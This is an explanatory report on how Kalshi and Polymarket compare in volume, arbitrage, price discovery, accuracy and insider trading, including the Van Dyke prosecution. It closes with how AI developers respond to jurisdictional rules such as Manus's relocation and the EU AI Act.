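Wash trading is easier to hide offshore, where one person can control many unnamed wallets, but fees discourage it. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) sets out Kalshi's published fee rate, at which passing a million 50-cent contracts between two accounts would cost $17,500. Polymarket's offshore exchange charged nothing on most markets until March, so part of the later fall in its volume could have come from wash traders stopping once fees made the practice unprofitable.

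Automated trading can also distort counts of trades. DefiLlama excluded one market on the Ukrainian football club Shakhtar Donetsk from a ranking because the market had 4.52 million trades averaging less than two cents each. Those trades were worth at most about $90,000 in total, so they would barely affect a ranking by dollar volume.

Open interest, the value of contracts that traders still hold, is harder to inflate because passing contracts back and forth doesn't add to it. On 18 November it was $319 million on the offshore exchange. DeFi Rate reports both $1.3 billion and $3.4 billion for Kalshi, and its daily series more than doubled overnight in late September, which suggests that the site changed how it counts. Kalshi's open interest is about four or eleven times the offshore exchange's, depending on which figure is used.

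### How a lead is lost

Liquidity doesn't always keep traders on the largest exchange. According to DefiLlama, Polymarket led in trading volume every month until September 2025. Kalshi then passed it, the two exchanged the lead for months, and Kalshi has stayed ahead since mid-April 2026. DefiLlama attributes the change to Polymarket's new fees and technical failures and to Kalshi's strength in sports. Opinion, another offshore exchange, rose even faster. It briefly had the most volume of any exchange in December 2025, then fell to third the next month and shrank to a fraction of its peak.

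Liquidity also gathers by subject, because a person trading on interest rates needs other people who trade on them. In the week of the Federal Reserve's July decision, Polymarket's offshore exchange still handled 53.5% of trading on economics, according to DeFi Rate's *Weekly Prediction Markets Volume Falls Below $10B For First Time Since June*. DefiLlama found that Polymarket's exchanges together had 87% of trading on video-game competitions. They also had all the trading on geopolitics, which Kalshi doesn't offer.

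Brokers can move liquidity between exchanges without their customers choosing one. Robinhood used to send its customers' orders to exchanges run by other companies, chiefly Kalshi. Robinhood and Susquehanna, a large trading firm, then jointly bought an exchange and renamed it Rothera. Since mid-June, Robinhood has sent about 40% of its prediction-market volume to Rothera, possibly without customers noticing. The other 60%, worth more than $150 million a day, still goes to Kalshi.

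Brokers also connect the licensed exchanges. Interactive Brokers compares prices on Kalshi, CME and its own exchange, ForecastEx, and sends each order to the cheapest. A small licensed exchange can therefore get trades from people who have never heard of it. Polymarket's offshore exchange is not among the three, so its main link to the American exchanges is traders who buy on both.

### A three-cent arbitrage

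Those traders are looking for arbitrage, a profit from price differences that doesn't depend on what happens. If "yes" costs $0.56 on Kalshi and "no" on the same event costs $0.41 offshore, a trader can buy one of each for $0.97. One of them will pay $1, so the trader gains three cents either way. Buying "yes" on Kalshi raises its price there, and buying "no" offshore lowers the price of "yes" there, so the gap closes.

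Costs use up most of the three cents. Kalshi's fee is 0.07 × *C* × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *C* is the number of contracts and *p* is the price, so it is highest for contracts near 50 cents. The table assumes 1,000 pairs, one month until the event, a 4% interest rate and $4 for offshore fees and moving money into cryptocurrency.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Payout of $1,000 minus purchase price of $970 | $30.00 |
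| Kalshi's fee | −$17.25 |
| Offshore fees and transfers | −$4.00 |
| Interest lost on $970 for one month | −$3.23 |
| Remaining profit | $5.52 |

If the event were three months away, the lost interest would rise to $9.70 and the trade would lose about a dollar. The trader also has to buy both sides before either price moves, or be left with an ordinary bet.

The exchanges may also disagree about what happened. *Two Models of Event Finality* (2026) notes that each half of such a trade settles under its own exchange's process. If both exchanges rule against the trader, neither half pays. The expected loss is $1,000 times the probability of that outcome, so a chance of about 0.55% cancels the $5.52 profit. Sometimes both halves pay instead, but a trader can't count on that.

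Contracts that look the same may measure different things. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, describe two contracts on New York's highest temperature. Kalshi used a weather station in Central Park, and Polymarket used one at LaGuardia Airport, which often records a different temperature. The researchers' matching software and their human checker both mistook the two contracts for the same one.

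### Price gaps between exchanges

Gebele and Matthes collected data from 2018 to August 2025 on more than 100,000 events across ten prediction markets. They used language models to find pairs of contracts on different exchanges that would pay out in the same circumstances, or in which one would pay out only if the other did. About 6% of events had such a match. They then compared prices on the seven exchanges with good enough data, allowing for fees and typical spreads.

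Prices usually differed by 2% to 4% after costs, even in the busiest markets. For many pairs of contracts, one exchange had the higher price almost the whole time both traded. For others, fees consumed the entire difference. A simulation that began in 2022 and always put its money into the most profitable gap available returned more than 1,200% from 15 trades over 800 days. That return doesn't show how much money the strategy could have handled, since a large order in a thin order book would soon have used up the good prices.

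The 2024 presidential election is a better test because it was heavily traded on both main exchanges, with $3.3 billion on Polymarket and more than $1 billion on Kalshi. Before the result, prices for a Trump victory differed by about three cents on average after costs, and at times by seven. But the contracts weren't identical, since Polymarket's depended on news networks calling the race and Kalshi's on the inauguration in January. Anyone who took opposite sides on the two exchanges to profit from the gap might have had money tied up on Kalshi for more than two months after election night.

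Gebele and Matthes conclude that such gaps come from obstacles to arbitrage rather than disagreement about the event. Those obstacles explain why a gap can last, but not why it opens. Kalshi's customers were mostly American and Polymarket's officially were not, so the two groups' different views of the election may have opened the gaps. The study excludes sports, now the largest subject on both companies' exchanges, and ends before Polymarket US opened, so gaps may be smaller today.

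### Arbitrage that traders could carry out

Within a single exchange, some price gaps close almost immediately. In *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026) examined 75 million snapshots of Polymarket's order books from 173 basketball games. Across 3,042 markets, they found seven moments when a trader could buy "yes" and "no" in the same market for less than a dollar in total. These lasted a median of 3.6 seconds. Some may not have been real, because another team found that small errors in Polymarket's data feed can create false gaps.

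*Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) studies price gaps across linked markets on Polymarket. In a three-candidate race, two candidates must lose, so a set of one "no" share on each candidate will pay $2 in total. A trader who buys the set for $1.97 gains three cents. Polymarket has a tool that exchanges this set for $2 immediately. It has no such tool for a set of "yes" shares, which will pay $1, so a trader who buys that set for less than $1 has to wait for the result.

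This difference seems to have a large effect. In order books from April and May 2026, the researchers found 2,098 profitable gaps on the "yes" side, where traders had to wait, and only 36 on the "no" side. More than half of the gaps they tried to time lasted at least 50 minutes. The rest lasted a median of 16 seconds on the "yes" side and eight seconds on the "no" side, though only five "no" gaps could be timed.

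Using data that includes 259 million trades, the researchers estimate that traders made about $1.12 million from these strategies, 97% of it from using the tool. The typical profit per use fell from about a dollar in the first half of 2024 to eight cents by early 2026, which suggests growing competition. An earlier study by Saguillo and colleagues put profits from linked markets at $29 million in one year. Gebele and colleagues find only $291,424 for the same year because they count a trade only if they can trace how the trader secured the profit. The lower figure is a safer measure of proven arbitrage, but it probably misses some arbitrage that did occur.

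No tool lets traders redeem a Kalshi share and an offshore share together for cash. A trader who buys both to profit from a price gap therefore has money tied up until the event is settled, just like a trader holding a set of "yes" shares. This helps explain why price gaps between exchanges can last for weeks, while some gaps within one exchange last seconds.

### Who trades on both sides of the legal line

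There seems to be no public evidence that identifies a professional firm trading on both the American exchanges and Polymarket's offshore one. Large financial companies have interests in the industry, but that doesn't show that they trade on the exchanges. Susquehanna co-owns Rothera, and Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, has invested in Polymarket.

Some traders probably use both Kalshi and the offshore exchange. A firm based in a country that both serve could do so legally, and outsiders couldn't easily identify its offshore wallets. Some offshore activity does look professional. Gebele and colleagues found that ten wallets made about 75% of the profit from Polymarket's conversion tool. Those wallets could belong to trading firms or skilled individuals, and their owners could be anywhere.

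American firms have more to lose from breaking the ban than ordinary users who hide behind a VPN, because a registered broker or trading company would put its other business at risk. The firms with the most money to spend on closing price gaps are therefore among the least likely to break it. Foreign firms can close some of these gaps, but they must keep money on both exchanges and pay in full for each half of a trade.

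The two pools would stay partly separate even without the ban. A "yes" share bought on Kalshi can only be sold on Kalshi, because each exchange writes and settles its own contracts, whereas Apple shares bought on one American stock exchange can be sold on another. Polymarket's main offshore exchange also uses cryptocurrency, so moving money between it and Kalshi takes time and costs something. If the CFTC let Americans use it, many more people could trade on price differences between the two exchanges, but they would still have to hold both sides of the trade until the event was settled.

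## How prices and inside knowledge pass between venues

Money moves slowly between Kalshi and Polymarket's offshore exchange, but information can move faster because anyone can see the prices on both. Traders on one can react to a price change on the other without having an account there. In the 2024 presidential election, the case researchers have studied most closely, Polymarket's price seems to have led Kalshi's even though Polymarket was closed to Americans. Secret information can enter prices in the same way. A US soldier is now on trial for allegedly using military secrets to make more than $400,000 on Polymarket.

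### Testing which price moves first

Suppose exchanges A and B list the same contract and news breaks just after 10:00.

| Time | Price on A | Price on B |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 10:05 | $0.54 | $0.50 |
| 10:10 | $0.53 | $0.53 |

Venue A's price moved first, opening a four-cent gap with venue B. B's price then rose three cents and A's fell one, so B made three-quarters of the adjustment. One episode is weak evidence, but researchers can estimate the same split over thousands of five-minute intervals. If B typically makes 75% of the adjustment, A has a "component share" of 75%.

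A second measure, the information share, also considers how much each price moves on its own. If the two exchanges' fresh moves are unrelated, A's share is

(*w*<sub>A</sub> × *s*<sub>A</sub>)² ÷ [(*w*<sub>A</sub> × *s*<sub>A</sub>)² + (*w*<sub>B</sub> × *s*<sub>B</sub>)²]

where *w* is an exchange's component share and *s* is the typical size of its fresh moves. If those moves are equally large on both exchanges, A's information share is 0.75² ÷ (0.75² + 0.25²), or 90%. If B's are three times as large, it falls to 50%.

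When both prices jump within the same five minutes, the data can't show which moved first, so researchers report a range. Even when one exchange clearly moves first, that doesn't prove traders on the other copied it, since they may have read the same news a few minutes later.

### Polymarket and Kalshi in the 2024 election

Ng, Peng, Tao and Zhou compared four platforms during the 2024 presidential race: Polymarket, Kalshi, Robinhood and PredictIt, a small American exchange that capped each trader's position at $850. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports as their main result that Polymarket's prices predicted Kalshi's later prices but not the reverse. When large trades were mostly purchases, prices tended to rise afterwards, including on other platforms.

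Ng and colleagues also found that the lead depended on which exchange was more liquid, probably because someone with valuable information earns more where a big order barely moves the price. Polymarket became much more liquid during 2024. According to Nechepurenko, the effect of a given order on its price fell more than tenfold before the election.

In *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets*, Aktuğ and Torul (2026) used prices for a Trump victory at five-minute intervals to calculate information shares for Polymarket, Kalshi, the British betting exchange Betfair and six bookmakers.

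| | January to November 2024 (six venues) | 4 October to 5 November 2024 (nine venues) |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 47.5% | 44% |
| Betfair | 37% | 6% |
| Kalshi | Not yet open for most of the period | 41% |
| Highest share of any bookmaker | 11% | 5% |

Kalshi appears to have almost caught up with Polymarket within a month of listing the contract, but the estimates for that month are very imprecise, with 90% confidence intervals of 1% to 65% for Polymarket and 1% to 42% for Kalshi. Formal tests couldn't distinguish Kalshi from the less informative venues. The evidence that exchanges led bookmakers is stronger, partly because bookmakers rarely changed their odds. When a gunman shot at Trump on a Saturday evening in July, prices on the exchanges moved at once, while bookmakers' odds did not change until staff updated them.

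Leadership in price discovery also changed during the campaign. From May to July, Betfair and the bookmaker William Hill each accounted for 30% to 45% of price discovery, and Polymarket for 5% to 10%. By autumn, Polymarket's share had risen to 30% to 45%. Aktuğ and Torul suggest that Polymarket reacted quickly because a formula set its prices. That explanation is doubtful, since Polymarket had already moved to an order book, but the measured shares don't depend on it.

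These results may not describe the exchanges today. Polymarket had about three times as much trading on the 2024 race as Kalshi, which has since overtaken it. If prices tend to move first on the more liquid exchange, Kalshi's probably now lead in sports. Polymarket's offshore exchange could still lead on interest rates, where it had more than half of trading in July. Prices on wars can't be compared because Kalshi has none. No published test seems to use data from 2026.

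### Accuracy by venue and subject

The exchange whose prices move first isn't necessarily the most accurate. *Prediction Markets? The Accuracy and Efficiency of $2.4 Billion in the 2024 Presidential Election* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) examined more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the campaign. Prices pointed to the correct outcome in 93% of PredictIt's markets, 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's.

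This ranking is a weaker measure of price quality than it seems, because the exchanges listed different markets. An exchange that lists only close races and correctly prices every favorite at 60 cents will score 60%, because 40% of its favorites will lose, while an exchange that lists only safe seats could score 95% with no more skill.

Clinton and Huang's evidence on daily price changes is harder to dismiss. In 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets, prices that rose one day tended to fall the next, according to DL News. This suggests that traders often overreacted.

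A fairer test is calibration, which asks whether contracts priced at 70 cents win about 70% of the time. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* measures it with 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025, by fitting the equation

ln[*P* ÷ (1 − *P*)] = *a* + *b* × ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the price and *P* is how often contracts at that price win. If *a* is zero and *b* is 1, prices match reality. If *b* is above 1, prices are too close to 50 cents, so favorites win more often than their prices imply and long shots win less often.

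The table gives the average *b* for trades made at least three hours before a market closed, and the true chance it implies for a 70-cent contract if *a* is zero. The Kalshi averages are calculated from the study's figures for each time range.

| Subject | Kalshi: *b* | Kalshi: true chance at 70 cents | Polymarket: *b* | Polymarket: true chance at 70 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.61 | 80% | 1.45 | 77% |
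| Sports | 1.15 | 73% | 1.06 | 71% |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.12 | 72% | 1.06 | 71% |

Polymarket is slightly better calibrated in all three subjects, the opposite of Clinton and Huang's ranking. This gives little support to the idea that a license makes prices more accurate. It also doesn't show that offshore prices are better, because the differences are small and the two exchanges' contracts aren't the same.

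How well a contract's price is calibrated depends more on its subject than on the exchange. On Kalshi, political contracts priced at 75 cents won about 89% of the time, while weather contracts at the same price won about 69%. Imperfectly calibrated prices can still be useful. Gomez Cram, Guo and colleagues found that market prices predicted company earnings more accurately than professional analysts did.

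### The few traders who move prices

A small minority of traders seems to produce most of Polymarket's accuracy. *Prediction Market Accuracy* (2026), by Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung, covers 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. According to The Jerusalem Post, about 3% of accounts did most of the price discovery. These traders tended to react first to new information and push prices toward the eventual outcome.

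Some accounts in any large group will look skilled by luck, so the researchers checked whether the traders who looked skilled also did well in data not used to select them. LeCompte reports in *Wisdom of a Few?* that 44% did. That is far more than luck would produce if only 3% of all accounts qualify as skilled, but most of the traders who looked skilled at first didn't stay that way.

The study separately flagged 1,950 accounts that opened shortly before one event and stopped trading after it, a pattern that could indicate inside knowledge. According to crypto.news, each dollar these accounts traded moved prices seven to twelve times as much as a dollar from a skilled trader. But they traded on too few events to explain why Polymarket's prices are accurate overall. Excluding insiders would therefore probably leave most of an exchange's prices about as accurate, though it might make prices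 on military secrets less accurate.

Licensed exchanges have informed traders too. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) studied 41.6 million trades on Kalshi and found that trades carried more private information in markets about a single named subject than in broader ones. Kalshi's market makers still earned twice as much per contract in the single-subject markets as in the broader ones, because other customers bought too many "yes" shares in markets that mostly settled as "no". Those customers' losses in effect covered what the market makers lost to better-informed traders.

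### How offshore prices reach Americans

Americans can see Polymarket's prices despite its geoblock, many of them without visiting the site. In October 2024, when Polymarket had no legal American exchange, Fortune (2024) published its election odds and quoted Harry Crane, the statistician who later estimated American trading offshore. Crane said that if he had to pick one market as the best single estimate, he would pick Polymarket.

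Polymarket's prices spread further in 2025 through Google Finance, Yahoo Finance and the social network X, according to the trading firm Keyrock's *Prediction Markets*. Polymarket US didn't open until the end of that year, so these services must have shown offshore prices at first. Kalshi has partnerships with the television networks CNN and CNBC. American viewers may therefore see odds from both companies without knowing which exchange they came from or who was allowed to trade there.

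Someone who wants only a forecast can get most of the benefit of an offshore exchange by reading its prices for free, and so loses little from the ban. Foreign traders can also read American news and Kalshi's prices. Arbitrage can help bring prices on the exchanges together, but so can traders who read the other exchange's price and adjust their offers.

Public prices can also spread errors and short-lived reactions. After President Biden's debate with Trump in June 2024, Polymarket's odds that Biden would leave the race rose from about 19% to roughly 50% within a day, Nechepurenko reports. The price of a Trump victory jumped by 11 cents but was only two cents above its starting point four hours later, so anyone who quoted the peak passed on a reaction that traders then largely reversed.

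Nechepurenko argues that such numbers can influence donors, journalists and party officials, who may abandon a candidate because traders seem to have done so. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect in Biden's case. The same people had watched the debate and were reading the polls, either of which could also have led them to abandon him.

### What a public blockchain reveals

Outsiders can search the public record of trades on Polymarket's offshore exchange for a wallet that was opened days before an event, used to bet all its funds on one unlikely outcome, and never used to trade again. They usually can't tell who owns it.

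Outsiders can't follow one Kalshi customer from trade to trade, but the exchange can check the customer's legal name against records such as a company's employee list. The CFTC's new trader-identity rule will strengthen this advantage. Journalists and researchers can therefore spot suspicious trading more easily offshore, while an exchange or regulator can identify the trader more easily onshore.

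A public record can also spread a secret before anyone investigates. Some traders run automated programs that look for suspected insiders and copy their bets. If an insider buys shares at eight cents, these programs may push the price to 20 cents. That jump may attract more traders or a news report, and the target of a military operation could see it too.

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) searches blockchain records for insider trading across the whole offshore exchange. It covers 435,672 markets that settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. The researchers looked for long-shot bets, defined as one wallet spending at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less.

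| Type of market | Long-shot bets that won |
|---|---|
| All markets | 14% |
| Politicians' speeches | 23.6% |
| Elections | 23.5% |
| Military and defense | 51.8% |

If prices were accurate, at most 35% of these bets would win. The military figure is even more surprising given evidence that long shots in political markets usually win less often than their prices imply. Winning long-shot bets outnumbered losing ones in five of the six two-hour periods before military markets closed.

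Betting on the American attack on Iranian nuclear sites on 21 June 2025 shows the pattern. Polymarket had separate markets on whether an attack would happen by Thursday, Friday, Saturday, Sunday or Monday. Researchers found only one long-shot bet on an attack in the Thursday and Friday markets, and it lost. In the other three markets they found 19, worth $164,292 in total and mostly placed in the hours before the attack on Saturday evening. Eight wallets made $1.8 million. Four of them bought almost only winning shares and sold almost none before the markets settled, as if their owners were certain of the result.

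None of this proves that any of the eight had secret information. Israel was already bombing Iran, so many people were betting on an American attack. But the US military used decoy bombers to hide its plans, which makes the timing of the bets hard to explain with public information alone.

One weakness of the 52% figure is that many of the bets depended on the same events. A single attack on Saturday settled three markets as "yes", so someone who bet yes on all three had three wins from one correct guess. A few surprise attacks could raise the win rate a lot even if no insiders were betting.

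Second, the researchers measured time to when a market settled, which can be hours after the event. Some of the late winning bets may have come from people who saw news of an attack before the price caught up. The researchers removed trades made after the event from their study of the Iran attack, but they don't mention doing so when describing the wider analysis.

The method can also miss insiders who split their money among several wallets to stay below $2,500. It is best used to decide which markets and wallets to investigate, and there is a strong case for examining military markets more closely.

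Polymarket can make secrets more valuable by wording its markets precisely. In a sample of markets on Israeli attacks on Yemen, "yes" shares for a particular day cost 10 cents on average, so a winning $1,000 bet made a profit of $9,000. For periods longer than a week, they cost 43 cents, and the same bet made about $1,325. The group recommends limiting such precise markets, requiring government ID and holding payouts on suspicious bets until the exchange has checked who placed them. It also suggests restricting or banning markets whose outcome a few officials can decide.

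### The Van Dyke case

Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a master sergeant in the US Army's Special Forces, is the first person to face criminal charges for alleged insider trading on a prediction market. Prosecutors say Van Dyke helped plan and carry out the raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026) sets out the timeline in the indictment:

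- **8 December 2025:** Van Dyke signed the latest of several agreements not to disclose information about the mission.
- **26 December:** Van Dyke opened a Polymarket account under the name Burdensome-Mix, then spent $33,934 on trades that would pay if Maduro lost power or US forces acted in Venezuela.
- **3 January 2026:** US forces captured Maduro. The trades made more than $400,000.
- **After the raid:** Van Dyke withdrew the money and asked Polymarket to delete the account.

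Those figures imply an average price of about eight cents per share if Van Dyke held all his shares until the markets settled. Traders therefore considered the events unlikely only days before they happened. Prosecutors say the request to delete the account was meant to hide who owned it. Polymarket says it reported the trading to US authorities and helped investigators.

Van Dyke faces five charges: using confidential government information for personal gain, stealing nonpublic government information, commodities fraud, wire fraud and handling the proceeds of a crime. The most serious fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison. The CFTC has filed a civil complaint in the same federal court, alleging insider trading and market manipulation (Fisher, 2026, *Opening statements in trial of soldier who allegedly bet on Nicolás Maduro's ouster*). The agency also intervened in the criminal case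 to oppose Van Dyke's request to dismiss it (Law360, *CFTC Weighs In On Criminal Case Over Soldier's Maduro Bet*).

Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty. The defense hasn't conceded that Van Dyke made the trades, but argues that they were bets, not swaps, and that anyone could have made them using public information. The lawyers also wanted to argue that Van Dyke had kept the secrecy agreements, since trading on a secret doesn't disclose it. Judge Margaret Garnett ruled that they can't present this to the jury as a defense to insider trading. The alleged wrong is using the information for profit, whether or not Van Dyke told anyone.

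The government's power over these trades depends largely on whether they were swaps, a question that also divides the courts in the states' cases against Kalshi. Garnett left that question for the trial, and the answer could decide three of the five charges. The wire fraud charge probably doesn't depend on it, so jurors could convict Van Dyke of wire fraud even if they decide that the trades were bets.

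*DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that prosecutors call the Maduro contracts "inherently economic" and say they would count as swaps even under the Sixth Circuit's stricter test. Their argument is stronger than Kalshi's argument that contracts on an ordinary baseball game are swaps, because Venezuela exports oil and the capture of its leader could directly affect oil production, sanctions and the country's debt.

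American law can reach trades made on an offshore exchange. The Commodity Exchange Act's swap rules apply to activity abroad if it has a direct and significant connection with US commerce. In the Van Dyke case, the alleged trader was an American soldier, the information belonged to the US government, and Polymarket has its headquarters in Manhattan. The reported arguments in court have been about what Van Dyke bought, not where the exchange was. A foreign official who traded on a foreign government's secrets would be much harder to prosecute in New York.

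The court chose a jury on 7 December, and opening statements were due the next day. Prosecutors plan to call members of Van Dyke's unit, who will probably testify in disguise and under false names. Van Dyke may also testify.

A conviction would show that people who trade offshore can face prison, but it would be little evidence of the risk to an ordinary American using a VPN, because Van Dyke isn't on trial for getting past the geoblock. An acquittal could mean only that jurors weren't convinced he used secret information. If they decide instead that the contracts weren't swaps, other courts won't have to agree, but later defendants will have a stronger argument. *How 'Swap' Fight Underpins Prediction Market Enforcement*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Debevoise, warns that federal enforcement power depends on whether courts treat such contracts as swaps.

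## How AI developers choose among jurisdictions

A country's law can apply to an AI developer if the company is based there, offers its model there, or uses computers there. A company based in Beijing might rent chips in Malaysia and sell subscriptions in Germany, and all three governments would have some power over it. For prediction markets, the customers' location mattered most, as the cases against Intrade and Polymarket showed. Hardware hardly mattered because an exchange needs little of it, but training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and the US government controls exports of many of the best ones.

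A developer can change any of the three, at very different costs.

| | How a developer can change it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Company seat | Move the headquarters, parent company and key staff abroad | Some staff won't move, and the old home government may object |
| Market | Delay a product in a country, or never offer it there | Lost sales and users in that country |
| Computing power | Rent chips in another country's data centres | Rent, and dependence on a supplier that a government can cut off |

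Developers have done all three in recent years. The best-documented moves were about American investment and chips. Data-protection law delayed most of the products that reached Europe late. There seems to be no public evidence that AI safety rules have made a company move.

### Manus's move to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports without step-by-step instructions. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan when it launched Manus in March 2025, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

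Two months later Butterfly Effect raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm. The US restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies. Butterfly Effect closed its Chinese offices, laid off employees and re-incorporated its parent company in Singapore, which let it get around those restrictions, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). In December 2025, Meta bought the company for about $2 billion. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

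By then Manus had changed its headquarters, its legal home and much of its staff, and was about to change its owners. The Chinese government still treated the sale as its business, because the company relied on Chinese talent and technology, Fortune (2026) reports. The review went as follows:

- **8 January 2026:** China's commerce ministry said it would examine the deal.
- **March:** Officials called the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing and then barred them from leaving China, according to Reuters reporting summarised by Quartz (2026).
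- **27 April:** After a foreign investment review, China ordered the parties to undo the sale, as described in Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026).
- **By 12 June:** Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee (2026), in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*).
- **11 August:** Manus told users it was becoming independent again. It gave some of them until 23 August to back up data created since the sale, which it would then delete.

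China was able to block the purchase of a company that was no longer based there. When the order came out, Tech Brew's *No exit from Beijing* (2026) called it unclear whether China could do this. Its success may not have come from legal authority over a Singaporean company. The two founders were in China and couldn't leave, which probably gave officials much of their leverage. Even after the paperwork to move a company's registration is done, its founders may still have families, property and citizenship in the country they left.

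The sale was also hard to undo because Manus employees had already moved into Meta's Singapore offices, and the departing investors Tencent, ZhenFund and Hongshan had already received their money, according to Capital Brief. By September the founders were back in control, but ownership was still unsettled, and Tencent might become the largest shareholder (China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026)).

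The April order also prohibited foreign investment in Manus, according to Fintech News Singapore (2026). If the company relocated to keep its access to foreign capital, the order took away the main benefit of relocating.

### Whether safety rules have moved anyone

Manus was one of many Chinese-founded startups to leave China. Tech Brew calls this "China-shedding" and says startups do it to escape tensions between the US and China, with Singapore's low taxes as a further draw. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, calls it "Singapore-washing". In mid-April it reported that Meta's purchase of Manus was speeding up the departures. Ten days later China blocked the deal, which may have changed other founders' minds.

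None of these explanations involves safety rules. A company that stops serving China also no longer has to follow China's chatbot rules, so avoiding them could have been a secondary motive, but there is no sign that it was one for Manus.

The idea that safety rules drive developers away comes mostly from predictions. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will push AI development towards places with little oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of that argument, adds that industry often uses "regulatory clarity" as a euphemism for minimal oversight. OpenAI would benefit from lighter rules, so its warning is weak evidence. The warning could still be right, since few binding safety rules have been in force long enough for developers to relocate in response.

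AI developers are more likely to choose a friendlier regulator within Europe than to move their companies, because it should cost much less. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has member states set up "sandboxes", in which developers test products under a regulator's supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that some developers will pick whichever national sandbox seems least strict.

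Security policy may become a stronger reason for AI developers to relocate than safety rules. In June 2026, the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and switched the models off worldwide (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have satisfied the order, because many foreign nationals live in the US. The government lifted the controls about two weeks later.

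That order affected customers everywhere because the company is based in the United States. A developer that depends on foreign customers might therefore want to be based elsewhere, but moving would be hard if its staff, investors and chips were mostly American. There is no public sign that Anthropic considered moving.

### The EU AI Act's reach

The EU AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and wherever it trained the model, so moving its headquarters does little to help a company avoid the Act. A developer outside the EU must usually appoint a representative inside it. According to the Act's preamble, a developer selling in Europe must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, even if it trained its models entirely elsewhere.

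Never releasing a model may not exempt a developer from the Act either, as Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. For example, the developer might use the model to run a service that it sells to Europeans. The preamble exempts purely internal uses only if they aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

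The maximum fine depends on worldwide sales, so it can be out of proportion to what a company earns in Europe. For example, two hypothetical developers with worldwide sales of €10 billion each would face a maximum fine of €300 million. If each spends €40 million a year on compliance and has a 5% annual chance of the maximum fine, which is an expected loss of €15 million, staying in Europe costs it €55 million a year. A developer that makes €500 million a year in Europe will stay, while one that makes €30 million will leave or wait. Large companies with small European businesses therefore have the most reason to withhold a product.

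Developers can also stay in Europe without fully complying. The Act requires them to publish summaries of their training data. When enforcement began in August, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 more as missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). The lab also criticised Google for covering a family of models in one document despite significant differences in how it had trained them.

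### Launches that Europe got late or not at all

Several well-known products have reached Europe late. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* lists the cases up to April 2025:

- Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe.
- Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram arrived 18 months after their American launch.
- Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results, arrived nine months late and in only eight EU countries.
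- Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for Apple devices, arrived late on iPhones. Apple blamed uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for large technology platforms.

Companies have an interest in blaming regulation for delayed launches. CEPA, a think tank that studies Europe and the US, reports that many European policymakers suspect companies of delaying launches on purpose to undermine the rules. Outsiders cannot check the companies' motives directly, but the pattern of delays offers some clues.

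The largest study is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the US or not at all, and the figure for the UK was 7%. The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each of the 68 delays and non-releases. They attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages.

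Data-protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially its limits on training with personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the study, and the Commission couldn't enforce them until two months after the study ended. The finding therefore can't show how developers will respond to the Act.

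The UK is a more informative comparison because its data-protection laws are broadly similar to the EU's, yet the EU had more product delays. GovAI attributes this to EU regulators enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to say how it applied to AI. If that's right, uncertainty about how a rule applies can delay a product as much as the rule itself.

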